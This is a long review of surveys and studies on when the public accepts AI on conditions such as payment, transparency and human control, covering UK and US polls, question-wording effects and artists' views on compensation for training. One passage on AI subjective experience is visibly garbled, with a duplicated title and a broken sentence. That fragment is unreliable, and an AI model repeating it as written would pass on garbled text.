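# Public acceptance of AI on conditions: what surveys and behaviour show about payment, transparency and control

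## What it means to accept AI on conditions

Conditional acceptance of AI means accepting a use of artificial intelligence only if a stated condition holds. A novelist may let a company train a language model on her books if it pays her, and a patient may let software read his scan if a doctor makes the final decision. Pollsters, economists and psychologists study such attitudes, mostly by asking people and less often by watching what they do. The results matter to governments, to AI companies and to researchers who train AI systems on human preferences, because leaving out the condition makes conditional acceptance look like unconditional acceptance or outright refusal.

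Many survey questions don't ask about the conditions on which people would accept AI. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. The question helps to identify outright rejection, but it doesn't show what the people who disagreed would accept. Simon Friis and James Riley tested a condition directly in their survey of 2,357 US adults, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. People rated occupations first with AI as it is, then imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, so nearly half of the second figure depended on that improvement.

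### Training and deployment

"Accepting AI" can refer to at least two things, training and deployment. In training, a developer builds a model from data such as books, pictures, medical records and posts. People who accept training agree to let their data or works be used this way. Deployment is the use of the finished system, and people who accept it are willing to use the system or have it used on them. An illustrator can use an image generator every day and still object to its developer training on her portfolio, and a patient who gladly gives his scans to research may not want software to decide on his mortgage application.

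The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, asked about both the training and the deployment of AI. On training, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. Attitudes to deployment varied by use. They were largely positive for software that estimates cancer risk from a scan, but largely negative for mental health chatbots and robotic care assistants. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 applications and found that five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variance in how acceptable an application was. So a condition that someone attaches to one use may be irrelevant to another.

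Accepting the deployment of an AI system can mean allowing it or being willing to use it, and people's answers may differ between the two. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether ten possible systems should be developed and whether they would use them, scoring a yes as 1 and a no as −1. An AI telemarketer averaged 0.26 for development and −0.08 for use, while an AI for IT support averaged 0.66 for development and 0.78 for use.

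### Payment, transparency and control

Most of the conditions in this literature concern payment, transparency or control. Payment means money, or something else of value, for the people whose data or works are used in training. Transparency means disclosing what went into a model, how a system reached a decision, or what an independent auditor found. Control means that people keep the power to decide. When a system is in use, this might be a human who can overrule it, a right of appeal or an off switch. In training, it is the power to consent beforehand and to withdraw later.

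Some conditions do not fit neatly under payment, transparency or control. Credit, where a developer names the people whose work it used, is partly disclosure and partly compensation in the form of reputation. Regulation can enforce conditions from any of the three categories. The categories also leave out what people mention most. Mun and colleagues asked each respondent what would reverse their judgement about a system, and 53.3% of the answers concerned how well it worked, including errors, bias and privacy. Effects on society, such as lost jobs, came up in 42.3%, and the manner of use, which includes human supervision, in 31.8%. (An answer could count under more than one heading.) The condition in Friis and Riley's survey was also performance. Payment, transparency and control are worth studying because a developer or legislature can decide to grant them, but they account for only part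 of the public's reluctance.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely reassuring

A condition is necessary if a person would refuse AI without it, and sufficient if it is enough by itself to make her accept. For a patient whose scan is read by software, a doctor's final say may be necessary but not sufficient, because he also wants the software to be accurate. Many conditions are neither. They make a person more favourable to AI without changing her decision, because she still refuses or would have accepted anyway.

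Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of a feature that raises support without being required for it. In a conjoint experiment, 14,239 respondents in seven countries chose between AI regulation proposals whose features the researchers varied at random. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first more often than proposals that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points. Yet proposals with the less popular features still scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and Lundgren and Tallberg infer that support for regulation does not depend on a specific design. That seems right for the average respondent, but a minority may still consider one feature decisive, and the average alone cannot show whether they do.

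There is also an opposite trap, where a condition matters a lot and appears to do nothing. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), or *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025)

In *What Do AI Researchers and the Public Believe?*, respondents rated a project to build AI with subjective experience on a scale from −2 to 2. Some were told that the project had no safeguards against painful experiences in the AI, some that it had them, and some nothing about safeguards. Learning that there were no safeguards lowered support by around 0.9 points, but learning that there were safeguards did not raise it, presumably because people who were told nothing had assumed they were in place. Testing only whether promised safeguards raise support would therefore have wrongly suggested that respondents don't care about them.

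### Three questions that sound alike

A pollster can ask, for example, whether an independent audit of an AI system would make people more comfortable, whether they would accept the system if it were audited, or whether the law should require an audit. A newspaper may well report the answers to all three questions as public demand for audits.

The comfort question measures whether a condition would make people more comfortable, but people can become more comfortable and still not accept the use. A woman who would never let software choose her treatment can truthfully say that an audit would make her less uneasy. The acceptance question measures whether she would accept one use under one condition. The requirement question is about rules for everybody, so enthusiasts who want to keep out irresponsible operators can answer yes, and so can people who reject the system altogether but expect to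 live with it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators, and not just companies, have the power to stop a seriously harmful product. Neither percentage shows how many people would accept AI once the law or the power existed.

Another weakness of asking people how a condition would change their attitude is that they may report the level of their attitude instead of the change. Graham and Coppock (2021) studied this problem in political polls in *Asking About Attitude Change* and call it response substitution. In 2017, a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock argue that these voters were saying they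 supported him anyway.

Graham and Coppock tested whether people can report how information changes their views, using a little-known state legislator whom a colleague had accused of harassment. When asked directly, a huge majority of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to vote for him, and most Republicans said it made no difference. But when only a random part of the sample saw the accusation, the pattern was the reverse: it lowered his rating by about two points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and barely changed it among Democrats. We can only guess how badly this distorts questions about comfort with AI, but the same problem can easily arise there, since a committed opponent can answer "no, an audit wouldn't help" simply to register opposition. Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their level of support twice, once with the information and once imagining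 they didn't have it. This worked better, though respondents still misjudged their own reactions.

Asking about acceptance and conditions in separate questions also does not show whether people would accept AI if the conditions were met. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a Swiss survey in two waves, has one question on how acceptable AI is in settings such as hiring, loans and prisoner release and another on the need for human control. The answers can show both attitudes for each use, but not whether a person who finds AI unacceptable in hiring and wants human control there would accept it with that control.

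### A hundred people

Suppose that, of 100 people, 20 accept AI training unconditionally, 30 accept it only if the developer pays them, 30 accept it only if the developer publishes an independent audit, and 20 would never accept it. If the developer does neither, 20 people accept. If it does only one of these, 50 accept, and if it does both, 80 accept. If a survey asked all 100 people whether they would accept AI training "under the right conditions", 80 would say yes.

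The figure of 80 is correct only for a developer that has met every condition. If a developer has met none of them and quotes that figure, it is counting 60 people who currently refuse.

Nor does the 80 say what the conditions are. Keep the 20 at either end and suppose that the 60 in the middle all insist on both payment and an audit, or that any one of the two would satisfy them:

| What the developer does | 30 want payment, 30 want an audit | All 60 want both | All 60 want either one |
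|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pays only | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Publishes an audit only | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Both | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In every column, 80 of the 100 people say they would accept AI under the right conditions. But payment alone is enough for 30 people in one population, none in another and 60 in the last. Researchers can tell these populations apart only by asking about each combination of conditions separately. Asking whether the law should require audits would not distinguish them, because all 100 people in each might say yes, including the 20 who would never accept AI.

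### What people say and what they do

Everything so far concerns stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would do. Revealed preferences are what their actual choices suggest they want, given the options and information they had. Hypothetical bias is the difference between people's answers about an imagined choice and their behaviour in a real one. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed tests of this bias in four branches of applied economics and found that it ranged from negligible to large. In many studies, it affected how many people opted in and the total they would pay, but not how they traded one feature against another. If that holds here, surveys should be better for ranking conditions than for estimating how many people will accept AI.

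Behaviour is also imperfect evidence of acceptance, mainly because of defaults. A default is what happens to a person who makes no choice. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% had joined six months after starting work; when the company enrolled them unless they objected, 86% to 96% had. Employees' preferences about pensions are unlikely to have changed that much. Similarly, a photographer whose pictures end up in a training set because she never found the opt-out form has revealed very little about whether she accepts training. The paper also lists complexity, limited experience, marketing and the tendency to favour the present among the reasons why choices can diverge from a person's actual interests, and several of these clearly apply to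 agreeing to terms and conditions.

### Four readings of a stated condition

A respondent who says she would accept AI training only if the developer published an audit may mean exactly that. The condition is then a real limit, and she refuses until the audit appears. Some people's limits are not negotiable. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that Friis and Riley found a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, where the promise of better and cheaper AI did not overcome rejection. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if it proved beneficial. A principled objection can also include a condition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition partly by agreement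 that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who agree are refusing on principle, but human control is at least part of what they would want instead.

How common such limits appear to be depends on how the question is asked. Mun and colleagues asked people to complete a sentence like "this should not be developed if...", and almost nobody replied that nothing would change their mind. Giving people a blank to fill in encourages them to name a condition, just as asking whether benefits would sway them encourages a firm no.

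People may also set conditions because they distrust the actor involved. A respondent may want an audit mainly because she does not believe the company. She might waive the condition for a public hospital, and an audit that the company paid for might not satisfy her. In Britain, 83% worried about public bodies passing data to private companies, which fits this reading, but without a matching question about public researchers we cannot tell how much of the worry is about companies and how much is about sharing. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI, which counts against this reading.

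A condition may also express a view of fairness, and this reading fits payment most naturally. A writer may demand a fee because she needs the money, or because she thinks it wrong for a company to profit from her work without giving her anything in return. The size of the fee should matter to a writer who needs the money. One who cares about fairness might accept a token sum, and might refuse a large one if other writers got nothing. There is little direct evidence. Mun and colleagues found that fairness came up more often than care for others in people's reasoning about two of the ten systems, an AI lawyer and an AI that decides who qualifies for government programmes. But the fairness concerns in those cases included biased decisions, which are a separate issue from who gets paid.

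Finally, the respondent may have had no view about audits until the interviewer mentioned them. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people are internally conflicted over most political issues and answer with whatever ideas come to mind first. If so, her reply is sincere but a poor forecast, because a news story about artists' pay next month may make her think of payment first. Researchers can partly check for this by asking the same people again with the conditions in a different order, since someone with a real limit should name it both times.

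## Opinion polls on rules, openness and human control

Pollsters have often asked representative samples of the public about AI rules and human control, and less often about openness. Payment comes up mainly in surveys about training data. With a good sample, pollsters can estimate fairly precisely how many people in a country would answer a question in a particular way. But few of the questions are about acceptance, and changing the wording can shift the answers by nearly 20 percentage points.

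### Britain

The Ada Lovelace Institute ran its UK survey with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The sample is unusually good because the institutes drew it from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, and 62% of the people they invited took part.

When asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% of respondents chose laws, 65% chose procedures for appealing against an AI's decision, and 61% chose information on how a system had reached a decision about them. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked, which made it easy to say yes to both laws and appeals.

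In the previous wave, in 2022/23, 62% had chosen laws. The institute treats such comparisons as signs of a trend, not conclusive evidence of change. Different people answered each time, the first wave left out Northern Ireland, and the second oversampled Black and Asian people, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills. Weighting should correct for most of this, and only 4% of respondents were from Northern Ireland, so sampling probably doesn't explain the ten-point rise. The questionnaire might explain some of it. The second wave covered a narrower range of uses and added chatbots, so respondents may have been thinking of different systems when they answered the question about comfort.

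For each use of AI, the institutes asked separately how beneficial and how concerning people found it:

| Use | Beneficial | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose chatbots | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing welfare claims | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

Several rows add up to well over 100%, so many people must have given both answers. For example, at least 30% of the public see facial recognition as beneficial and are also concerned about it. These people are the most likely to accept a use on conditions, but the survey didn't ask what their conditions were for each use. The averages also don't show differences between groups. Among Black respondents, 57% were concerned about facial recognition in policing, as were 52% of Asian respondents.

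On openness, the institutes did mention a trade-off, telling respondents that AI can make decisions faster and more accurately than people but that it may not always be possible to explain them. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation, while 62% wanted an explanation every time. The 62% apparently includes the 37% who said that humans, not computers, should make these decisions. If so, about a quarter of the public would accept AI conditionally, letting a computer decide as long as somebody could always explain the decision. The 37% rejected automated decisions altogether. A wish for human control can therefore be either a condition for accepting AI or a refusal of it, and a poll that offers only the words "human control" will mix the two.

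### The United States

American pollsters mostly ask what the government should do. On 24–28 September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same about the government promoting innovation.

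The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found even larger majorities. 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Distrust of AI companies may be part of the reason, since 74% had little or no trust in their leaders. It is less clear what respondents meant by control. 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents, which is the concern an off switch would mainly address.

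Two other polls this autumn asked about regulation and about who should be in charge. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. When respondents picked the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The pollsters were working for an organisation just launched by Alex Bores, a politician known for his fights with the AI industry, and the wording of that choice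 strongly favoured the public.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the most detailed questions on control. The institute, an American research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The respondents came from opt-in web panels, which people volunteer to join, so the sample is a weaker basis for national percentages than AP-NORC's. The institute replies that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 with similar results, but this is only partly reassuring because YouGov's panel members are volunteers too.

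### "Not until it is proven safe"

People who demand an off switch for AI might still reject AI that had one. Questions with the word "until" are better evidence of conditional acceptance, because they state a condition and imply that development may go ahead once it is met.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned it. The pollsters described "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across many tasks and work on its own, and "superhuman" AI, which would greatly exceed the best humans at almost all mental tasks. Respondents then chose from a range of views on how each should be developed. For expert-level AI, 17% chose never and 40% chose only after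 it is proven safe and controllable. The institute's headline finding is that 64% believe superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed.

The 64% combines two groups with quite different views. In the full results of the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, which leaves about 34% who wanted proof of safety first. The split matters more than the total to a government deciding whether to ban superhuman AI or license it.

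Roughly one American in six rejects expert-level AI under any condition, and three in ten reject superhuman AI. These are probably the best available estimates of outright refusal, but they may be too low. The question doesn't specify what would count as proof or who would judge it, so respondents who think proof is impossible could have chosen "not until" when they meant "never". The estimates also concern systems that respondents had to imagine from a description, so they don't measure views about today's chatbots and scanners.

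Quinnipiac offered respondents four views on what AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. It is risky to compare Quinnipiac's 30% with the Future of Life Institute's figures, because "evaluated" is a much weaker condition than "proven", since an evaluation can find that a system is unsafe.

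### Which questions measure acceptance

Some well-known poll questions don't mention any conditions for accepting AI. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. The answers are useful for tracking the public mood, but they don't show whether concerned people would accept AI with safeguards, without them or not at all.

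Sorted by whether they ask about comfort, acceptance or a requirement for everybody, the main questions look like this:

| Pollster or source | What people judged | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Whether laws would make them more comfortable | 72% yes | Comfort |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Explanations and accuracy in AI decisions | 62% always want an explanation | Requirement, partly acceptance |
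| Ortutay and Sanders | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important | Requirement |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Compulsory independent safety standards | 86% support | Requirement |
| Navigator Research | More or less regulation | 66% more | Requirement |
| Gold | Who should decide the future of AI | Voters of both parties chose the public | Requirement |
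| AI Policy Institute | A guaranteed off switch | 86% agree | Requirement |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What AI companies should do about pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated | Acceptance of development |
| Future of Life Institute | How expert-level AI should be developed | 17% never, 40% not until safe | Acceptance of development |
| AI Policy Institute | A local data centre with guardrails, or none | 47% allow, 38% ban | Acceptance |
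| Pew Research Center | Excitement and concern | 52% more concerned | None of the three |

The polls include few questions about acceptance, and these are about what others should be allowed to build. None is about whether respondents would themselves use a particular system, or let it make decisions about them, if its owner met a particular condition.

The data-centre questions are the most informative, because the AI Policy Institute changed the conditions for allowing the centres but kept the alternative, a ban, the same. When voters had to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the centres came with guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to allow them. The guardrails combined safety, security and transparency rules with job protections such as retraining, so the poll cannot show which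 of them changed voters' answers. People may also oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their size and electricity use.

The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those percentages seem to come from a different question, in which the only alternative was a data centre without rules and 73% of all voters chose the guardrails. In that question, people who wanted no data centre had no other option except "not sure". When a ban was an option, acceptance was 47%.

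Support for a ban on advanced AI also depends on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A pollster who had asked only about the ban and no regulation could have reported that most voters want prohibition. The ban was itself conditional, lasting only until research proved the systems safe.

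### Agreement across parties and among heavy users

Human control has the broadest support. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans make it a high priority, and in the AI Policy Institute's survey 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed with the off switch. Support for a formal review before release was also nearly equal, at 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. The parties differ somewhat more on regulation in general. Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans support more of it.

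Democrats and Republicans agree less on the pace of AI development and on foreign policy. In an AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting independently. Both groups want somebody to keep control of AI, but they may not accept the same institution doing it.

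People who use AI a lot are almost as likely as the public overall to want more regulation. In Navigator's poll, 62% of frequent users and 57% of those who say they love the technology wanted more regulation, compared with 66% overall. This is decent evidence that support for conditions isn't limited to people who dislike AI. However, in the Future of Life Institute's survey, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group.

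Knowing about AI seems to affect opinion differently from using it. The Future of Life Institute's pollsters tested respondents on what current systems can do, and 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI either never or only once it is safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. Heavy use and good knowledge clearly don't always go together, and a campaign to inform people about AI could well make them more demanding.

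### How much the wording matters

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question began with a statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and it cited their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In response, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it. Support was 58% to 61% in other versions of YouGov's question. A more neutral version by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% in favour and 25% against. Part of this drop may come from the answer options rather than the question, because 20% of Rethink Priorities' respondents took a neutral position. All the versions found more support than opposition, though the majority in Rethink Priorities' poll was narrow.

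Swings of that size can also occur in polls on other subjects. YouGov tested leading questions about whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights. Compared with neutral wording, wording that favoured leaving moved the share who wanted to leave by 18 points, and wording that favoured staying moved answers by 13 points.

Campaigners and industry groups accuse each other of exploiting this. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, criticises an AI survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. One statement in the survey described an economy "already rigged for the elite" in which new technology would "further stack the deck", and 64% agreed. ITIF is right that this is little evidence of people's views on AI, because anyone who resents elites or the cost of living has a reason to agree. By contrast, *Perceptions of Artificial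 Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a study of 2,142 Americans, found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation among those who saw them.

Polls can also suffer from agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 71% of Americans supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing such regulation. If that 37% really opposed it, at most 63% could have supported it.

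*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI by averaging respondents' ratings of three statements, two in favour and one against, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score for the opposing statement was reversed before averaging. This reduces the bias from people who tend to agree with any statement, but does not remove it, because two statements favour slowing AI and only one opposes it. A respondent who strongly agrees with all three scores 7, 7 and a reversed 1, for an average of 5. That is above the midpoint of 4, so she counts as a mild supporter of slowing AI even though she has contradicted herself. With a second opposing statement, her average would have been exactly 4.

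The Future of Life Institute's results contain a similar contradiction. Of the respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development. Yet "slow, heavily regulated" development had the most support in the same group, so at least a few respondents must have supported both. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures, including the 86% for an off switch, also come from statements that people could agree or disagree with. Lundgren and Tallberg used the same format for one of their measures, which recorded how far respondents agreed that AI "requires regulation".

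There is less evidence about question order. Fox News warns readers that order can influence its results, but doesn't say by how much in that warning. The Future of Life Institute's survey is an obvious candidate for such an effect. Before giving their views on superhuman AI, respondents read that proponents see enormous benefits and that critics "warn of extreme risks". If the questions were asked in the order the results were published, respondents had also just considered human extinction as a reason not to build it. An inexpensive experiment that moved the list of risks to the end for half the sample would show whether order affected the answers.

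Respondents may have different technologies in mind when asked about AI. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans split 42% to 41% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, while Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a replication by secondraven, attributes the gap to what people think "AI" means. The answer options must matter too, since Pew let people say they were equally excited and concerned, and 38% did.

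Pollsters can reasonably address these concerns by varying the wording and seeing whether the result holds. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about federal oversight in eight ways. Five questions made them choose between oversight and a lighter approach, so there was no single statement to agree with and agreement bias couldn't inflate support. Support ranged from 59%, for having the government test leading models for national-security risks, to 78%, when the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation. This is not a pure test of wording, because the eight questions concern somewhat different policies and the institute wrote them all. Still, wording alone seems unlikely to produce a majority every time. The polls are good evidence that most Americans want binding safety rules for AI, though they can't reliably show whether that majority is three-fifths or four-fifths.

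### Is support for safeguards cheap?

Respondents give up nothing by agreeing to an off switch in a poll, and most of these questions don't mention slower progress, higher prices or a worse product. Many people also don't seem to feel strongly about their views. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. In the poll that Gold reported, AI came last of 13 issues. But according to Navigator, the share who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

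People can sincerely hold an opinion even if it is a low priority for them. Most people want restaurant inspections but have never based a vote on them. A low priority does, however, weaken any prediction that people will act, for example by giving up a useful product, when a company fails to meet their conditions.

Some pollsters have tried to answer the objection by including a drawback in the question. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent standards with a question that said they might slow AI development. However, most respondents did not see slower development as a drawback, since 77% in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop.

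The AI Policy Institute paired most of its poll options with the strongest objections to them, such as slower innovation. Respondents still preferred mandatory standards, which suggests that support does not collapse when people hear about a drawback. The margin depended on the alternative. Only 8% chose no regulation over mandatory standards, but 22% preferred voluntary review of the most capable models to required review. However, respondents only read about the drawbacks, and support might be weaker if they had to experience them.

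Few respondents to the British question on explanations put accuracy first, even though a less accurate system could miss their cancer or refuse their loan. But the question didn't specify how much accuracy they would lose. A patient might give up a little accuracy for an explanation but not a lot. To find where she would change her mind, researchers have to state the amounts, as they do in choice experiments.

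## Surveys on consent, credit and payment

Artists, authors and people who live near proposed data centres have more at stake in AI than most respondents to national polls. Developers may want to use their work or the land near their homes, and surveys can ask what they would want in return. But most of the samples are small or self-selected, and few questions show whether people would accept AI only if they were paid or just think AI companies owe them payment.

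### Consent, credit and compensation

Creative workers often sum up their demands on AI training as "consent, credit and compensation". They want developers to ask before using a work, name its creator, and pay or otherwise reward her. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, trace the phrase to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples.

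Kyi and colleagues interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers for about an hour each. All 20 wanted compensation if AI trained on their work, and almost all wanted companies to ask them first. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and a freelancing website, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. They are more useful for showing what the terms "consent", "credit" and "payment" leave out.

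Consent to AI training may not last as models improve. Almost all the interviewees thought generative AI was not yet good enough to replace them, and some were relaxed about training for that reason. One software engineer said he would be much more reluctant if the tools could learn enough from his code to threaten his job prospects. A writer didn't mind AI training on work she had already sold, but worried that it might one day write a convincing novel. Both were agreeing to let weak models train on their work, and a developer can't treat that as permission to train much stronger ones.

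Consent to AI training is hard to withdraw. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that the influence of someone's data remains in a model's parameters after training, and removing it can mean retraining the whole model. They also argue that people can't foresee what they are agreeing to. For example, an actor who records her voice for audiobooks may find that a model trained on the recordings can also imitate her giving financial advice. This is a strong argument against relying on one-time consent, but withdrawal is still useful because it can keep a creator's work out of the next model.

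One programmer told Kyi and colleagues that employees couldn't really stop their company from training AI on their code. Other interviewees thought consent unnecessary because their employer owned whatever they made at work. A staff survey could easily record both views as acceptance, even though the programmer only thought he had no choice. Several interviewees were also far more protective of personal projects than of what they made for an employer, so answers to a question about "your work" may depend on which kind people have in mind.

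The interviewees disagreed most about credit. Some wanted recognition, but others thought they weren't famous enough for credit to matter, or that it belonged to their employer. A few didn't want their names attached to output they couldn't control. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work.

All of this assumes that creators know when a developer has used their work. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They describe a sequence in which people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have any real influence. Many artists haven't been informed. In NAVA's survey of Australian artists, *AI risks and benefits for contemporary arts practice*, 61% didn't know whether their work had appeared on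 a generative AI platform without permission.

Asking each author for consent is possible on a small scale. *FicSim* (2025) built a dataset of fan fiction by writing to each author separately, explaining the project and letting them withdraw at any time. A company that trains on millions of works could hardly do the same by hand.

### What 459 artists chose

The most detailed figures on payment come from *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 459 artists conducted between March and September 2023. About half were recruited through social media, flyers, emails and personal contacts, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. Eighty percent of the artists agreed that the creators of AI models should have to disclose in detail what art they train on.

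The artists agreed much less about payment. When Lovato and colleagues asked what compensation would be fair for training on their art, they answered as follows:

| Answer | Artists | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A share of profits (three versions) | 115 | 24.7% |
| A flat fee | 55 | 11.8% |
| No payment, but no profit for for-profit companies | 106 | 22.8% |
| No payment, but no profit for anyone else | 27 | 5.8% |
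| Not comfortable with any listed option | 42 | 9.0% |
| Would donate the use of the art | 82 | 17.6% |
| Doesn't need to profit | 22 | 4.7% |
| Other | 10 | 2.2% |
| A tax | 6 | 1.3% |

The answers add up to 465, six more than the 459 artists. The researchers probably double-counted the six who proposed a tax. This barely affects the percentages.

The summary of the results is more misleading. Lovato and colleagues write that 51% of respondents didn't need compensation but cared about who was profiting. That figure includes 104 artists who would donate their art or didn't need to profit, and who expressed no objection to others profiting. Only 133 artists, or 29%, chose an answer that ruled out profits for others.

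The answers are more informative when grouped by what a commercial developer could do about them. Some form of payment was the choice of 170 artists (37%), while 104 (22%) asked for nothing. Another 175 (38%) either objected to companies or other people profiting or were uncomfortable with every option. Going by their answers, a company couldn't persuade most of these 175 by offering more money. Some might still accept a large enough fee, but the survey didn't include that question.

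The survey also didn't ask whether artists would allow training at all. It asked about fair compensation "in exchange for" the use of their art, so an artist who chose a flat fee may still prefer that nobody train on it. The 37% therefore doesn't estimate how many artists would agree to training if a developer paid them.

*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed the answers of 252 of these artists, all living in the United States and actively practising. The results were very similar: 81% wanted disclosure, about 34% chose one of the four payment options, 22% wanted no payment and no for-profit use, and 20% would donate their art. This similarity doesn't confirm the original findings, because both analyses used the same survey answers.

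The reanalysis does add a breakdown of how artists combined their answers. The 18 artists with the most common combination saw AI as both a threat to art workers and a good development for art. They wanted disclosure and thought they should own AI images in their style, yet they would donate their work for training. For them, at least, disclosure wasn't a step towards getting paid. Another ten artists would donate their work and opposed compulsory disclosure. No combination accounted for more than about 7% of the sample, so terms designed for a typical artist would suit very few artists.

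### Authors, AI researchers and the public

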